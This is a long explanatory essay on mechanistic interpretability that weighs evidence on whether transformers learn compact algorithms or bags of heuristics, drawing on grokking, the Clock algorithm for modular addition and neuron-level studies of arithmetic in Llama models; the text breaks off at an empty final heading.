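# Do trained transformers contain algorithms or collections of heuristics? The evidence from modular arithmetic and grokking

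## The question and the test case

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other chatbots. Its designers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what the network outputs. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get from a question to an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method from the weights and the intermediate values the network computes. Some have found short, general procedures, while others have found large collections of narrow rules that together usually give the right answer. Much of the debate uses arithmetic as a test case because the right answers are known, and modular addition in particular because researchers can also list every possible question.

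Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way with a modulus of 12. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 equals 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The whole addition table has 49 entries. Suppose a network trains on 34 of them and never sees the other 15, which include 5 + 4. The 34 examples alone do not determine the missing entries, because 7<sup>15</sup> different tables (nearly five trillion) agree with them, including the modular addition table.

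The network could have stored the 34 answers one at a time. It then has nothing to go on for 5 + 4 and will be right about one time in seven. Or it could have picked up partial rules, each of which applies to some pairs and raises the score of several answers. Three made-up rules are enough for this case:

| Rule that applies to 5 + 4 | Answers whose score it raises |
|---|---|
| Both numbers are 4 or more | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
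| One number is odd, the other is even, and the sum is at least 7 | 0, 2, 4 |
| The first number is 5 and the second is 3, 4 or 5 | 1, 2, 3 |

None of these rules singles out 2, but 2 is the only answer that all of them raise, so it ends with the highest score. Finally, the network could have a procedure that works for any pair: start at 5 on a circle of seven positions and go four steps forward, through 6, 0 and 1, to 2. (The procedure that researchers later read out of trained networks is a relative of this one, carried out with sines and cosines.)

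Testing the network on unseen pairs quickly reveals whether it has only stored the table. The test can't distinguish the partial rules from the general procedure, because enough overlapping rules will also fill in all 49 entries correctly. Distinguishing those two requires examining the network's internal computations.

Memorisation is storing the answers to individual training examples, which doesn't help on new ones. Networks can do this even when there is no pattern to find. In *Grokking Modular Arithmetics*, Liu (2023) trained a small network on a table filled in at random, and it learned the training entries without generalising. A heuristic is a simple rule that applies to some inputs and raises the score of plausible answers, but doesn't determine the answer by itself. An algorithm here means a compact procedure whose steps explain why it gives right answers on inputs never seen in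 training.

People dispute where heuristics stop and algorithms begin. *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts any "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from data as a heuristic, and concedes that almost anything breaks down into heuristics if the bag may be infinitely large. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which is about a transformer trained on the board game Othello, suggests that a list of rules with a short generating description may simply be an algorithm running in parallel. The commenter's example is a textbook circuit that adds numbers in a fixed number of parallel steps. Each gate performs a trivial logical operation, and someone inspecting the gates one by one would see no algorithm, yet a short recipe can generate the entire circuit for numbers of any length.

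The rule about 5 and its partners 3, 4 and 5 is hard to classify because it is one of 49 rules of the form "if the first number is *a* and the second is within one step of *b*, raise the scores of the three answers around *a* + *b*." Someone who found only one of these rules in a network would call it a heuristic, but someone who found all 49 and the formula behind them might well call the set an algorithm. The working definitions don't settle which label fits the full set, and a good part of the dispute is about cases like this.

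### How a transformer gets to an answer

Suppose the input is "5 4 =". The network treats it as three tokens, or symbols. For each token, it looks up a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 128 entries in the experiments described below. The embeddings start out random, so at first nothing in them indicates that 5 is next to 6.

Each embedding begins a running vector at its position in the input, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step in roughly this form, leaving out some rescaling:

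*vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output*

Because the parts only ever add, one can take the final vector and ask how much each of them contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. The network gives its answer at the "=" sign, so attention has to bring information about the 5 and the 4 there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) then works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, 512 of them in one network discussed below. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and passes it through a simple function, which in many small models just replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by that activation:

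*MLP output = Σ<sub>n</sub> σ(w<sub>n</sub> · h + b<sub>n</sub>) v<sub>n</sub>*

Here *h* is the running vector, *w<sub>n</sub>* holds the weights with which neuron *n* reads it, *b<sub>n</sub>* is a constant, σ is the simple function and *v<sub>n</sub>* is what the neuron writes. One can interpret any neuron as a rule of the form "when the vector looks like this, add that", so neurons are a natural place to look for heuristics. But an algorithm in a transformer would have to be built from the same neurons.

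After the last layer, a set of weights turns the vector at "=" into logits, one score for each possible answer. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the model's answer is the one with the highest score.

Training adjusts all the weights by gradient descent. The loss measures how little probability the network gives to the right answers on the training examples, and each step nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. Many of the experiments add weight decay, which also pulls each weight towards zero:

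*new weight = old weight − η × (nudge from the loss) − η × λ × old weight*

The learning rate η sets the size of the steps and λ sets the strength of the decay. A common choice in this literature is η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so the decay shrinks each weight by a thousandth at every step. A weight that did nothing to lower the loss would halve in about 700 steps. The decay continues after the network gets every training example right, when there is little loss left to reduce.

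Researchers keep some examples out of training and use them to test the model. Accuracy on these held-out examples, also called validation or test accuracy, measures generalisation.

### The discovery of grokking

Training and held-out accuracy normally rise more or less together, and when a network has fitted its training data perfectly but fails on held-out data, practitioners expect little from further training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), a team mostly at OpenAI, reported an exception in *Grokking*. They gave small transformers part of the table for an operation and tested whether they could fill in the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol instead of digits, so the networks had to learn how the symbols relate from the equations alone.

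Power and colleagues used the modulus 97 for all of their modular tasks. The best-known curve in the paper comes from division rather than addition. Dividing *x* by *y* modulo 97 means finding the number that gives *x* when multiplied by *y*. There are 9,312 such equations, and the network, which had two layers and about 400,000 weights outside its embeddings, trained on half of them. It got nearly all of its training examples right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the held-out half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there came close to perfect only near one million. For much of that time the held-out loss was getting worse, which means the network was becoming more confident in wrong answers. Power and colleagues named the late improvement grokking, after a word for deep understanding from a Robert Heinlein novel.

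The famous curve is for division, but this matters less than it might seem. Multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, if the network sees only arbitrary symbols. Division corresponds to subtraction in the same way, and the two operations needed about the same amount of data.

The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network sees. Power and colleagues measured this on a different operation, combining the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. When training covered around 25 to 30% of that table, removing one more percent of the data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. Compounded from 30% down to 25%, that makes the time to generalisation at least five times as long, while the time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed. They saw a similar pattern on every task where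 the networks generalised. With plenty of data, the training and held-out curves stay much closer together, so the long delays occur with data sets near the smallest that work. On one of the more complicated formulas, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network memorised the training examples but never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

Weight decay also more than halved the amount of data needed on the same table of rearrangements, compared with most of the other training variants the team tried. It is not necessary for generalisation, though. The team left it out of the million-step division run to show how late generalisation can begin.

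Most later work on modular addition builds on the somewhat different set-up in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The paper trained a single-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data, using all of those 3,800 pairs at every step.

| | Power and colleagues, best-known run | Nanda and colleagues, main run |
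|---|---|---|
| Operation and modulus | Division, 97 | Addition, 113 |
| Layers | 2 | 1 |
| Share of table used for training | 50% | 30% |
| Weight decay (λ) | None | 1 |
| Training accuracy near 100% | Before 1,000 steps | Early in training |
| Held-out accuracy near 100% | Near 1,000,000 steps | Around 10,000 steps |

In this second set-up, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, the family of techniques that includes weight decay. This seems to conflict with the division run, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. Why grokking happens is a separate question.

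A less famous experiment in *Grokking* gave some of the training equations wrong answers, taken at random from other equations. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so they had learned the wrong answers too, and up to about 1,000 such errors did little to reduce accuracy on held-out equations. A network can evidently hold a general solution and many memorised exceptions at once, so whether a whole network has memorised or generalised is a poor question to ask.

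### Tools for looking inside

Three techniques supply most of the evidence in the dispute, and none of them settles it alone.

Ablation removes part of a network, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much accuracy falls. A collapse shows that the network needed that part, but a part may still matter if accuracy doesn't change, because transformers often have redundant pathways that can compensate. Researchers also ablate everything except a proposed circuit, the subset of parts that is supposed to carry out the task. Good performance then shows that the circuit is sufficient. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. Neither test shows what a part computes, because removing a neuron that belongs to an algorithm can reduce accuracy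 as much as removing one that holds a useful heuristic.

Activation patching copies activations from a model's run on one input into its run on another. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) ran large language models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the output of a single component with its output for "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. A big shift is causal evidence that the component carries information that affects the answer, but it doesn't identify that information. Both numbers and the operation differ between these two prompts, so a researcher who wants to know which of them the component tracks has to choose inputs that differ in only one respect.

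A probe is a simple model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. For Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 candidates. The probes succeeded only at the last position in the prompt, and only from layer 16 onwards. The answer can therefore be read from the activations there, which helps narrow down where the model computes it. But this doesn't show whether later layers use what the probe reads, and a powerful enough probe may do part of the calculation itself. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see whether it does nearly as well. A successful answer probe also gives almost no evidence about whether the model uses an algorithm or a sum of heuristics, since both would leave the right answer in the activations.

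### Two answers, and what hangs on them

One answer is that training can produce an algorithm compact enough for people to read from the weights, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition modulo 113. Nikankin and colleagues defend the other answer for ordinary arithmetic in large language models. They argue that the models get correct results by combining many narrow heuristics, rather than by using a robust algorithm or wholesale memorisation.

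Both answers have been applied well beyond arithmetic. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a LessWrong essay, presents the hypothesis that deep learning in general is something like an automatic search for programs that fit the data. Quanta Magazine has described today's generative AI in nearly opposite terms, as having learned "scores of disconnected rules of thumb".

The answer affects how far researchers can reverse-engineer a network. If the network runs a compact algorithm, a researcher can write the algorithm down, work out where it should succeed and fail, and check those predictions. If it runs thousands of heuristics, a faithful description may have to list nearly all of them. Each heuristic might be easy to understand while their combined behaviour stays hard to predict.

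The answer also affects how we should expect a network to behave on unfamiliar inputs, which Barez and colleagues list among the things developers do not understand about the systems they build. A general procedure should keep working wherever its steps still apply, while heuristics should fail on inputs where few of them are active or where several support the same wrong answer. Experiments on the small networks test this less severely than the perfect scores suggest. A network trained on addition modulo 113 has no symbol for any number above 112, so its held-out examples are only new pairings of numbers that appeared many times in training.

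## The case that training finds algorithms

The best evidence that training can produce an algorithm comes from a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. They worked out from its weights that it adds numbers by adding angles. They wrote this procedure as a formula and tested it by removing some parts of the network and replacing others with their mathematical descriptions. They called the procedure Fourier multiplication, but most people now call it the Clock algorithm.

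### Adding with angles

The numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is the modulus, can be placed at equal distances around a circle. Each number then has an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn brings a point back to where it started, so the sum's position gives the remainder after division by *p*. With a modulus of 7, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

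The network doesn't store the angles themselves. Its embedding for each number contains the coordinates of the point on the circle, which are the cosine and sine of the angle, so it needs a way to get the coordinates of the sum from the coordinates of the two numbers. Rotating the plane by an angle *y* moves the point (1, 0) to (cos *y*, sin *y*) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin *y*, cos *y*). The point at angle *x* is cos *x* times the first of these plus sin *x* times the second, so the rotation moves it to the point with coordinates

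*cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y*

*sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y*

For 5 and 4 modulo 7, the cosines are −0.22 and −0.90 and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2, the sum of 5 and 4 modulo 7.

The network still has to turn this point into a score for every possible answer. Suppose the answer *c* sits at angle *z*. Multiplying the two coordinates of the sum by the two coordinates of *c* and adding the results gives

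*cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z = cos(x + y − z)*

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The angle *z* is fixed for each answer, so this step only multiplies by constants, which ordinary output weights can do.

One circle works in principle, but it leaves very little distance between the right answer and its neighbours. The network therefore uses several circles at once. At frequency *k*, a number's position goes round the circle *k* times as the number runs from 0 to *p*, so *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/*p* (in radians, where 2π is a full turn). The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies:

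*logit(c) ∝ Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)*

Here are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7:

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Every frequency gives the right answer its maximum score, but the wrong answers that score next highest depend on the frequency. At frequency 1 they are the right answer's neighbours, 1 and 3, and at frequency 2 they are 5 and 6. When the network adds the scores from both frequencies, those of the wrong answers partly cancel, and the right answer's lead over the closest wrong answer grows from 0.38 to 1.60.

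The cancellation matters much more for a modulus of 113. On a single circle with 113 positions, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The ratio between two answers' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their scores, so the network would have to multiply its scores by about 1,500 to make the right answer ten times as likely as the best wrong one. That would take large weights, which weight decay penalises. The trained network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6. This gap is large enough to make the right answer about ten times as likely with almost no scaling.

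### How a transformer multiplies

A transformer can easily look up sines and cosines, because its embedding is a table with one entry per number. Scoring the answers is also easy. The hard step, between these two, is multiplying a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Most operations in a transformer only add vectors or multiply them by fixed weights, and no combination of those operations can produce this product.

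Attention can produce one. At the "=" sign, each attention head (one of four parallel copies of the attention mechanism in this network) takes a weighted average of information from the positions of *a* and *b*. Call the weight on the first number *A*. The weight on the second is then almost exactly 1 − *A*, since less than half a percent goes to "=" itself. If *v*(*a*) and *v*(*b*) are what the head copies from the two positions, its output is

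*A v(a) + (1 − A) v(b) = ½[v(a) + v(b)] + (A − ½)[v(a) − v(b)]*

Nanda and colleagues found that *A* itself follows a wave. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/113, a formula of the form

*A = ½ + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb)*

accounts for 98 to 99% of the variation in every head, with one frequency per head. To see what this does, take β = 0 and suppose the head copies sines, so that *v*(*a*) = sin *wa*. The last part of the output is then α(cos *wa* − cos *wb*)(sin *wa* − sin *wb*). Multiplying out the brackets gives −α(sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*), which is −α sin *w*(*a* + *b*), plus some terms that depend on only one of the two numbers. The sine of the sum comes straight out of the attention head.

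Two of the four heads make products this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two copy nearly the same information but have opposite attention patterns, so their products cancel and the heads pass on larger copies of the sines and cosines at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these two heads make up for it.

That leaves the MLP to supply the products for the remaining frequencies. Each neuron adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero, and the bend at zero is enough to create a product. If *u* and *v* are each either 1 or −1, then

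*max(0, u + v) = ½(1 + u + v + uv)*

exactly. For values in between, which includes most cosines, the output still contains a product but also contains other terms. The neurons then have to add up in a way that keeps the product and gets rid of the rest.

### The evidence from the trained network

A modulus of 113 has 56 different frequencies, and a table of stored answers would not obviously rely on some more than others. The trained network's embeddings had a substantial component at only six, and later layers used five of those.

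The same five frequencies appear in the rest of the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines of a single frequency, together with their products, account for more than 85% of the variation in activation. These neurons form groups by frequency, and each group affects the output scores almost exclusively at its own frequency. Nanda and colleagues then looked for the sums that the Clock algorithm uses. For each of the five frequencies, they found one combination of neurons that tracks cos *w*(*a* + *b*) and another that tracks sin *w*(*a* + *b*). That cosine or sine accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation in each combination.

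The network produces about 1.44 million scores, 113 for each of the 12,769 pairs. The five-cosine formula, with only five coefficients to fit, accounts for 95% of the variation in them. This fit is informative because it uses so few frequencies. Finding cosines in the scores would mean little by itself, since a sum of cosines at all 56 frequencies can reproduce any pattern that depends only on how far an answer is from the right one. If a network gave the right answer a high score and every other answer the same low score, all 56 frequencies would contribute equally, and any five would account for only about 9% of the variation.

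A good fit doesn't show that the network relies on the structure that fits, so Nanda and colleagues edited the network and measured its loss, the average of −ln(probability of the right answer). The unedited network has a loss of 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, so on average it gives all but about one four-millionth of the probability to the right answer.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
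| No change | 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Keep only the ten MLP directions that feed those frequencies | 1.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.3 |
| For comparison: equal probability for all 113 answers | 4.7 |

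The ten directions are one cosine and one sine for each of the five key frequencies. The network did worse than guessing when they were removed, and slightly better than the full network when they were all that the MLP sent to the output. The rest of the MLP's contribution was therefore making the answers a little less certain. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other frequencies did no harm. The circuit is therefore both necessary and sufficient, which is unusual, and would be very hard to explain if the network were a lookup table that happened to be somewhat periodic.

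Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave similar results but used different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data, and every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm. However, the formula fit some networks much better than others. It accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores of a network trained on 70% of the table, but only 64% for one trained on 80%, even though both answered almost perfectly. Three networks trained with dropout (which switches off random neurons during training) instead of weight decay reached about 99.6% accuracy with eight or nine key frequencies each, and the formula accounted for 71 to 74% of the variation in their scores.

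### What the analysis left open

In the main network, 79 neurons didn't fit the single-frequency description well. Nanda and colleagues left these unchanged when they replaced the others, and they didn't explain the sixth frequency in the embeddings.

The bigger gap is the MLP. They showed what goes into it and what comes out, but not how hundreds of neurons with a bend at zero manage to produce clean sines and cosines of the sum. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, made this criticism, and one of them, Lawrence Chan, had worked on the original analysis. They found an answer for a simplified transformer that always gives the two numbers equal attention and learns a relative of the Clock algorithm known as the Pizza algorithm. In that network, the MLP receives the sum at half its proper angle and has to double it. Each neuron responds most strongly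 at some angle of its own, which depends on a number φ, and writes to the scores with a shift of 2φ. If *s* is the angle of the sum and *t* the angle of a candidate answer, then

*∫ max(0, cos(s/2 + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − t)*

where the integral runs over a full turn. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. The network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral in the way that students first learn to, by adding up thin rectangles under a curve, with one neuron per rectangle. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 150 more transformers. But in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, attention does part of the multiplying, so the explanation doesn't carry over unchanged.

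He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found something similar in two-layer networks without attention. Each neuron gives a noisy and biased signal about the answer. Among neurons that share a frequency, the angles are spread almost evenly around the circle, so the noise cancels when the network adds their signals. He, Wang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. One of these neurons would look a lot like a heuristic if examined alone. The case for calling the whole network an algorithm is that one formula describes all the neurons and explains why their errors cancel.

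None of this explains why training arrives at sines and cosines. As *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out, training need not discover these features just because they can represent modular addition.

### The same identities in an image generator

The result might depend on the set-up, in which the network reads abstract symbols and picks one of 113 answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) instead trained a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Handwritten letters from A to W stood for the numbers from 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23.

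In the simplest version, each number always had the same picture. The model memorised its training pairs, stayed near chance on the held-out pairs for a long time, and then generalised. Its attention weights and the information that attention copied both concentrated on frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. By the MLP, products of waves from both numbers had mostly replaced waves that depended on only one. Kim and colleagues then looked for the cosine and sine of the sum at each of the four frequencies, and the angle-addition identities accounted for 87 to 96% of the variation. No other frequency accounted for more than 1%.

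This is good evidence that the algorithm doesn't depend on having a score for each answer, since this model outputs pixels. But it is only partly independent of the earlier work, because the model is still a one-layer transformer and, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a number that is always shown as the same picture is close to being a symbol. A good fit to the activations is also weaker evidence than the edits that Nanda and colleagues made.

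A harder version used 256 different pictures for each number. The same architecture now failed to generalise, and making it wider didn't help. Adding an MLP before the attention layer raised held-out accuracy to 94%, apparently because the MLP sorted the pictures into one cluster per letter before any arithmetic took place. The concentrated frequencies appeared early in the 50 steps of noise removal and then faded. When Kim and colleagues inserted a partly noised picture of a wrong letter at an early step, the model could often correct it. From step 20 onwards it never did, which suggests that the model computes the sum first and uses the remaining steps to draw the answer.

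### From one network to deep learning in general

Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026) argues for the broader claim that training generally finds algorithms, in large networks as well as small ones. Furman's hypothesis is that deep learning works because it searches for "simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data", where compositional means built from small steps that each use only a few inputs. Furman doesn't claim to have come up with the idea and describes it as widespread among researchers at the leading AI companies and in interpretability.

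The model for this kind of search is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of learning from the 1960s. The ideal learner considers every program that reproduces the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever finish. Furman hypothesizes that gradient descent reaches a similar kind of result by a completely different method, and says the hypothesis still needs a precise formulation.

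The main example from a realistic network is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues analyzed in 2020. Neurons in its early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones respond to things like eyes, wheels and windows. By tracing strong connections backwards, the researchers found that a neuron for dog heads gets its input from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A neuron for cars gets its input from neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies, in the places where a car would have them. The same edge detectors help to find both wheels and faces, so the network resembles a program with shared subroutines. But a snout raises the score for "dog head" without settling it, which is how this debate usually defines a heuristic. InceptionV1 is strong evidence that networks build complicated detectors out of simpler ones, and weaker evidence that they run algorithms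 in the sense that the Clock network does.

Furman's next argument comes from approximation theory. According to a textbook theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough neurons. The trouble is how many it may need. For functions of *d* inputs with *r* derivatives, keeping the error below ε takes a number of parameters that grows at least as fast as

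*(1/ε)<sup>d/r</sup>*

for any method whose parameters vary continuously with the function. With *r* = 2 and an error of 1%, and leaving aside a constant, this is 10 parameters for one input and 10 billion for ten inputs. An image with a million pixels would need more parameters than there are atoms in the universe. Networks of ordinary size nonetheless classify such images well, so the functions they learn must have some special structure.

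Furman thinks the structure is compositionality, and the best support for this comes from comparing deep and shallow networks. Take the function that doubles a number between 0 and 1 if it is below one half, and otherwise doubles its distance from 1. Its graph is a tent with two straight sides. Applying it twice gives two tents, and applying it 20 times gives a zigzag with 2<sup>20</sup> straight pieces. A network with 20 layers can compute the zigzag with two neurons per layer, because each layer applies the function once. A network with one layer gets at most one new bend from each neuron, so it needs over a million neurons. Many functions that mathematicians have used to separate deep from shallow networks have a similar step-by-step structure. Furman acknowledges that these functions are mostly artificial and don't prove that real tasks are compositional.

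The third argument is about generalisation. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on real labels and the same architecture on random ones. It fitted both, but generalised only from the real labels. So a network that can memorise everything doesn't necessarily do so. A preference for simple programs would explain the difference, because real labels have a short explanation, while random labels have none and can be fitted only with something like a lookup table.

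The arguments from approximation and generalisation are good arguments against memorisation but much weaker ones against heuristics. A few thousand rules, each using a handful of features, also need far fewer parameters than a lookup table and also generalise when the data has structure. Ruling out heuristics would require showing that training's bias towards simplicity is strong enough to produce a short exact procedure rather than a longer collection of rules that works almost as well. One commenter on the essay, who had done a PhD in a program-synthesis lab, expected networks to find a fairly simple solution but not the simplest, with modular parts and a lot of messy coupling between them. That seems compatible with nearly all of the indirect evidence.

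Training also can't find some short programs. A pseudorandom function is a compact procedure whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A large enough network can implement one if its weights are set directly. But if gradient descent could learn the function from examples in a reasonable time, it could be used to distinguish pseudorandom outputs from truly random ones, which would break standard cryptography. Furman raises this example in reply to a comment and takes it to show that learning by gradient descent differs from the Solomonoff ideal. So the thesis has to be that training finds short programs of some kind that gradient descent can reach, rather than the shortest program. Nobody has worked out exactly which programs those are.

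Furman also concedes that cases as clean as modular addition are "very rare", and that the known examples are consistent with algorithms being a strange exception. Interpretability tools usually explain only a small part of a real language model, and less convincingly than they explain modular addition. Furman's explanation is that the programs are there but not organised by neuron, much as the logic of a video game is hard to find by probing the transistors of the chip that runs it. On this account, the modular addition network is readable because it is shallow and heavily regularised. That may be right, and it would explain why we lack direct evidence of algorithms in most networks, but it doesn't replace that evidence.

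## The case that networks are collections of heuristics

Researchers have direct evidence of how language models do ordinary arithmetic, and much of it suggests that they use heuristics. The most detailed study is by Nikankin and colleagues, who examined four models trained on general text: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. (The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.) They gave the models no further training on arithmetic because they wanted to know what ordinary training produces.

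Each problem consisted of two whole numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations and an equals sign, with division rounded down to a whole number. The models read a number like 226 as a single token, and the team used only problems whose answer is also a single token. A model therefore had to produce the whole answer at once, with no written working. Some of the models were much better at this than others:

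| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores flatter Pythia and GPT-J, because half of the division problems have the answer 0.

### From a whole model to a few thousand neurons

The team first patched attention heads and MLP layers one at a time, using problems that the model got right. In Llama3-8B, most of the MLP layers mattered but very few attention heads did. Separate heads copy information about the first number, the operation and the second number to the "=" sign. Cutting off any information that these three tokens' positions had received from earlier positions did not change performance, so each head carries information about only one token. The "=" sign is apparently the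 first position with information about both numbers, so the later MLP layers have to do the arithmetic there.

By then, the first MLP layer has added simple facts about each number. One of its neurons is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers ending in 8.

To check that they had found the right parts, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of everything else with averages and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

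*faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)*

Each term is the right answer's score divided by the highest score that any answer gets. The baseline is this ratio when averages replace every part of the model. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96. Multiplication had the lowest value, 0.90, and also needed 20 attention heads instead of six. This measure slightly overstates how well a circuit performs, because a circuit that ranks the right answer a close second scores nearly as high as one that ranks it first, even though its answer would be wrong.

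The team then patched individual neurons in the middle and late MLP layers and found that few had much effect. Keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness, which comes to 3,200 neurons per operation over 16 layers. The operations share some of these neurons. On average, 54% of the neurons that are important for at least one of two operations are important for both.

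### The rules

For each of these neurons, the team plotted its activation for every pair of numbers and looked at which answers its output raises. Many of the plots had patterns that a person can recognise, and the team sorted them into five types:

| Type of rule | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in some interval | Subtraction with a result from 150 to 180 |
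| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Multiplication involving multiples of 13 |
| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | Addition with a 6 as the result's tens digit |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | Subtraction, where the neuron raises 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated values | Division with a result of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

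The multiplication neuron is an example of what Nikankin and colleagues call a direct heuristic, one that itself promotes plausible answers. The ten answers it promotes most, which include 364, 585 and 975, are all multiples of 13. Indirect heuristics respond to one of the two numbers in the problem, and their outputs often make no sense as answers. For example, a neuron in layer 16 that responds to small numbers promotes 922, 169 and 322, among others. The team thinks such neurons produce information for later layers to use.

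The study's running example is 226 − 68 = 158. This prompt activates the layer 24 neuron for results from 150 to 180, and it also fits many other rules, such as "the first number is even". To see how such rules can combine to single out one answer, suppose that five of them each add 1 to the scores of certain answers. The first rule below comes from the study. The other four are of types found in the study, but I did not take them from particular neurons, and I invented the size of the boosts.

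| Rule | 158 | 152 | 458 | 168 | 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remainder 2 after division by 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Each of these rules boosts at least 31 answers, but 158 is the only answer that all five boost. Its one-point lead over 152 and 458 makes it only 2.7 times as likely as either. If ten neurons applied each rule and each neuron added half a point, the lead would be five points, and 158 would be about 150 times as likely as either.

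A neuron can detect that the result falls in a certain range from a rough estimate, which a weighted sum of the two numbers' sizes can supply. It is less obvious how a neuron can detect the last digit of the result before the network has done the subtraction, because that requires subtracting modulo 10. Similarly, a rule about remainders after division by 3 requires subtracting modulo 3. Some of these heuristics therefore contain a small modular arithmetic problem, much like the one that Nanda and colleagues' network solves with the Clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues show that neurons with these patterns exist and matter, but not how the network computes the patterns.

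### Matching neurons to rules

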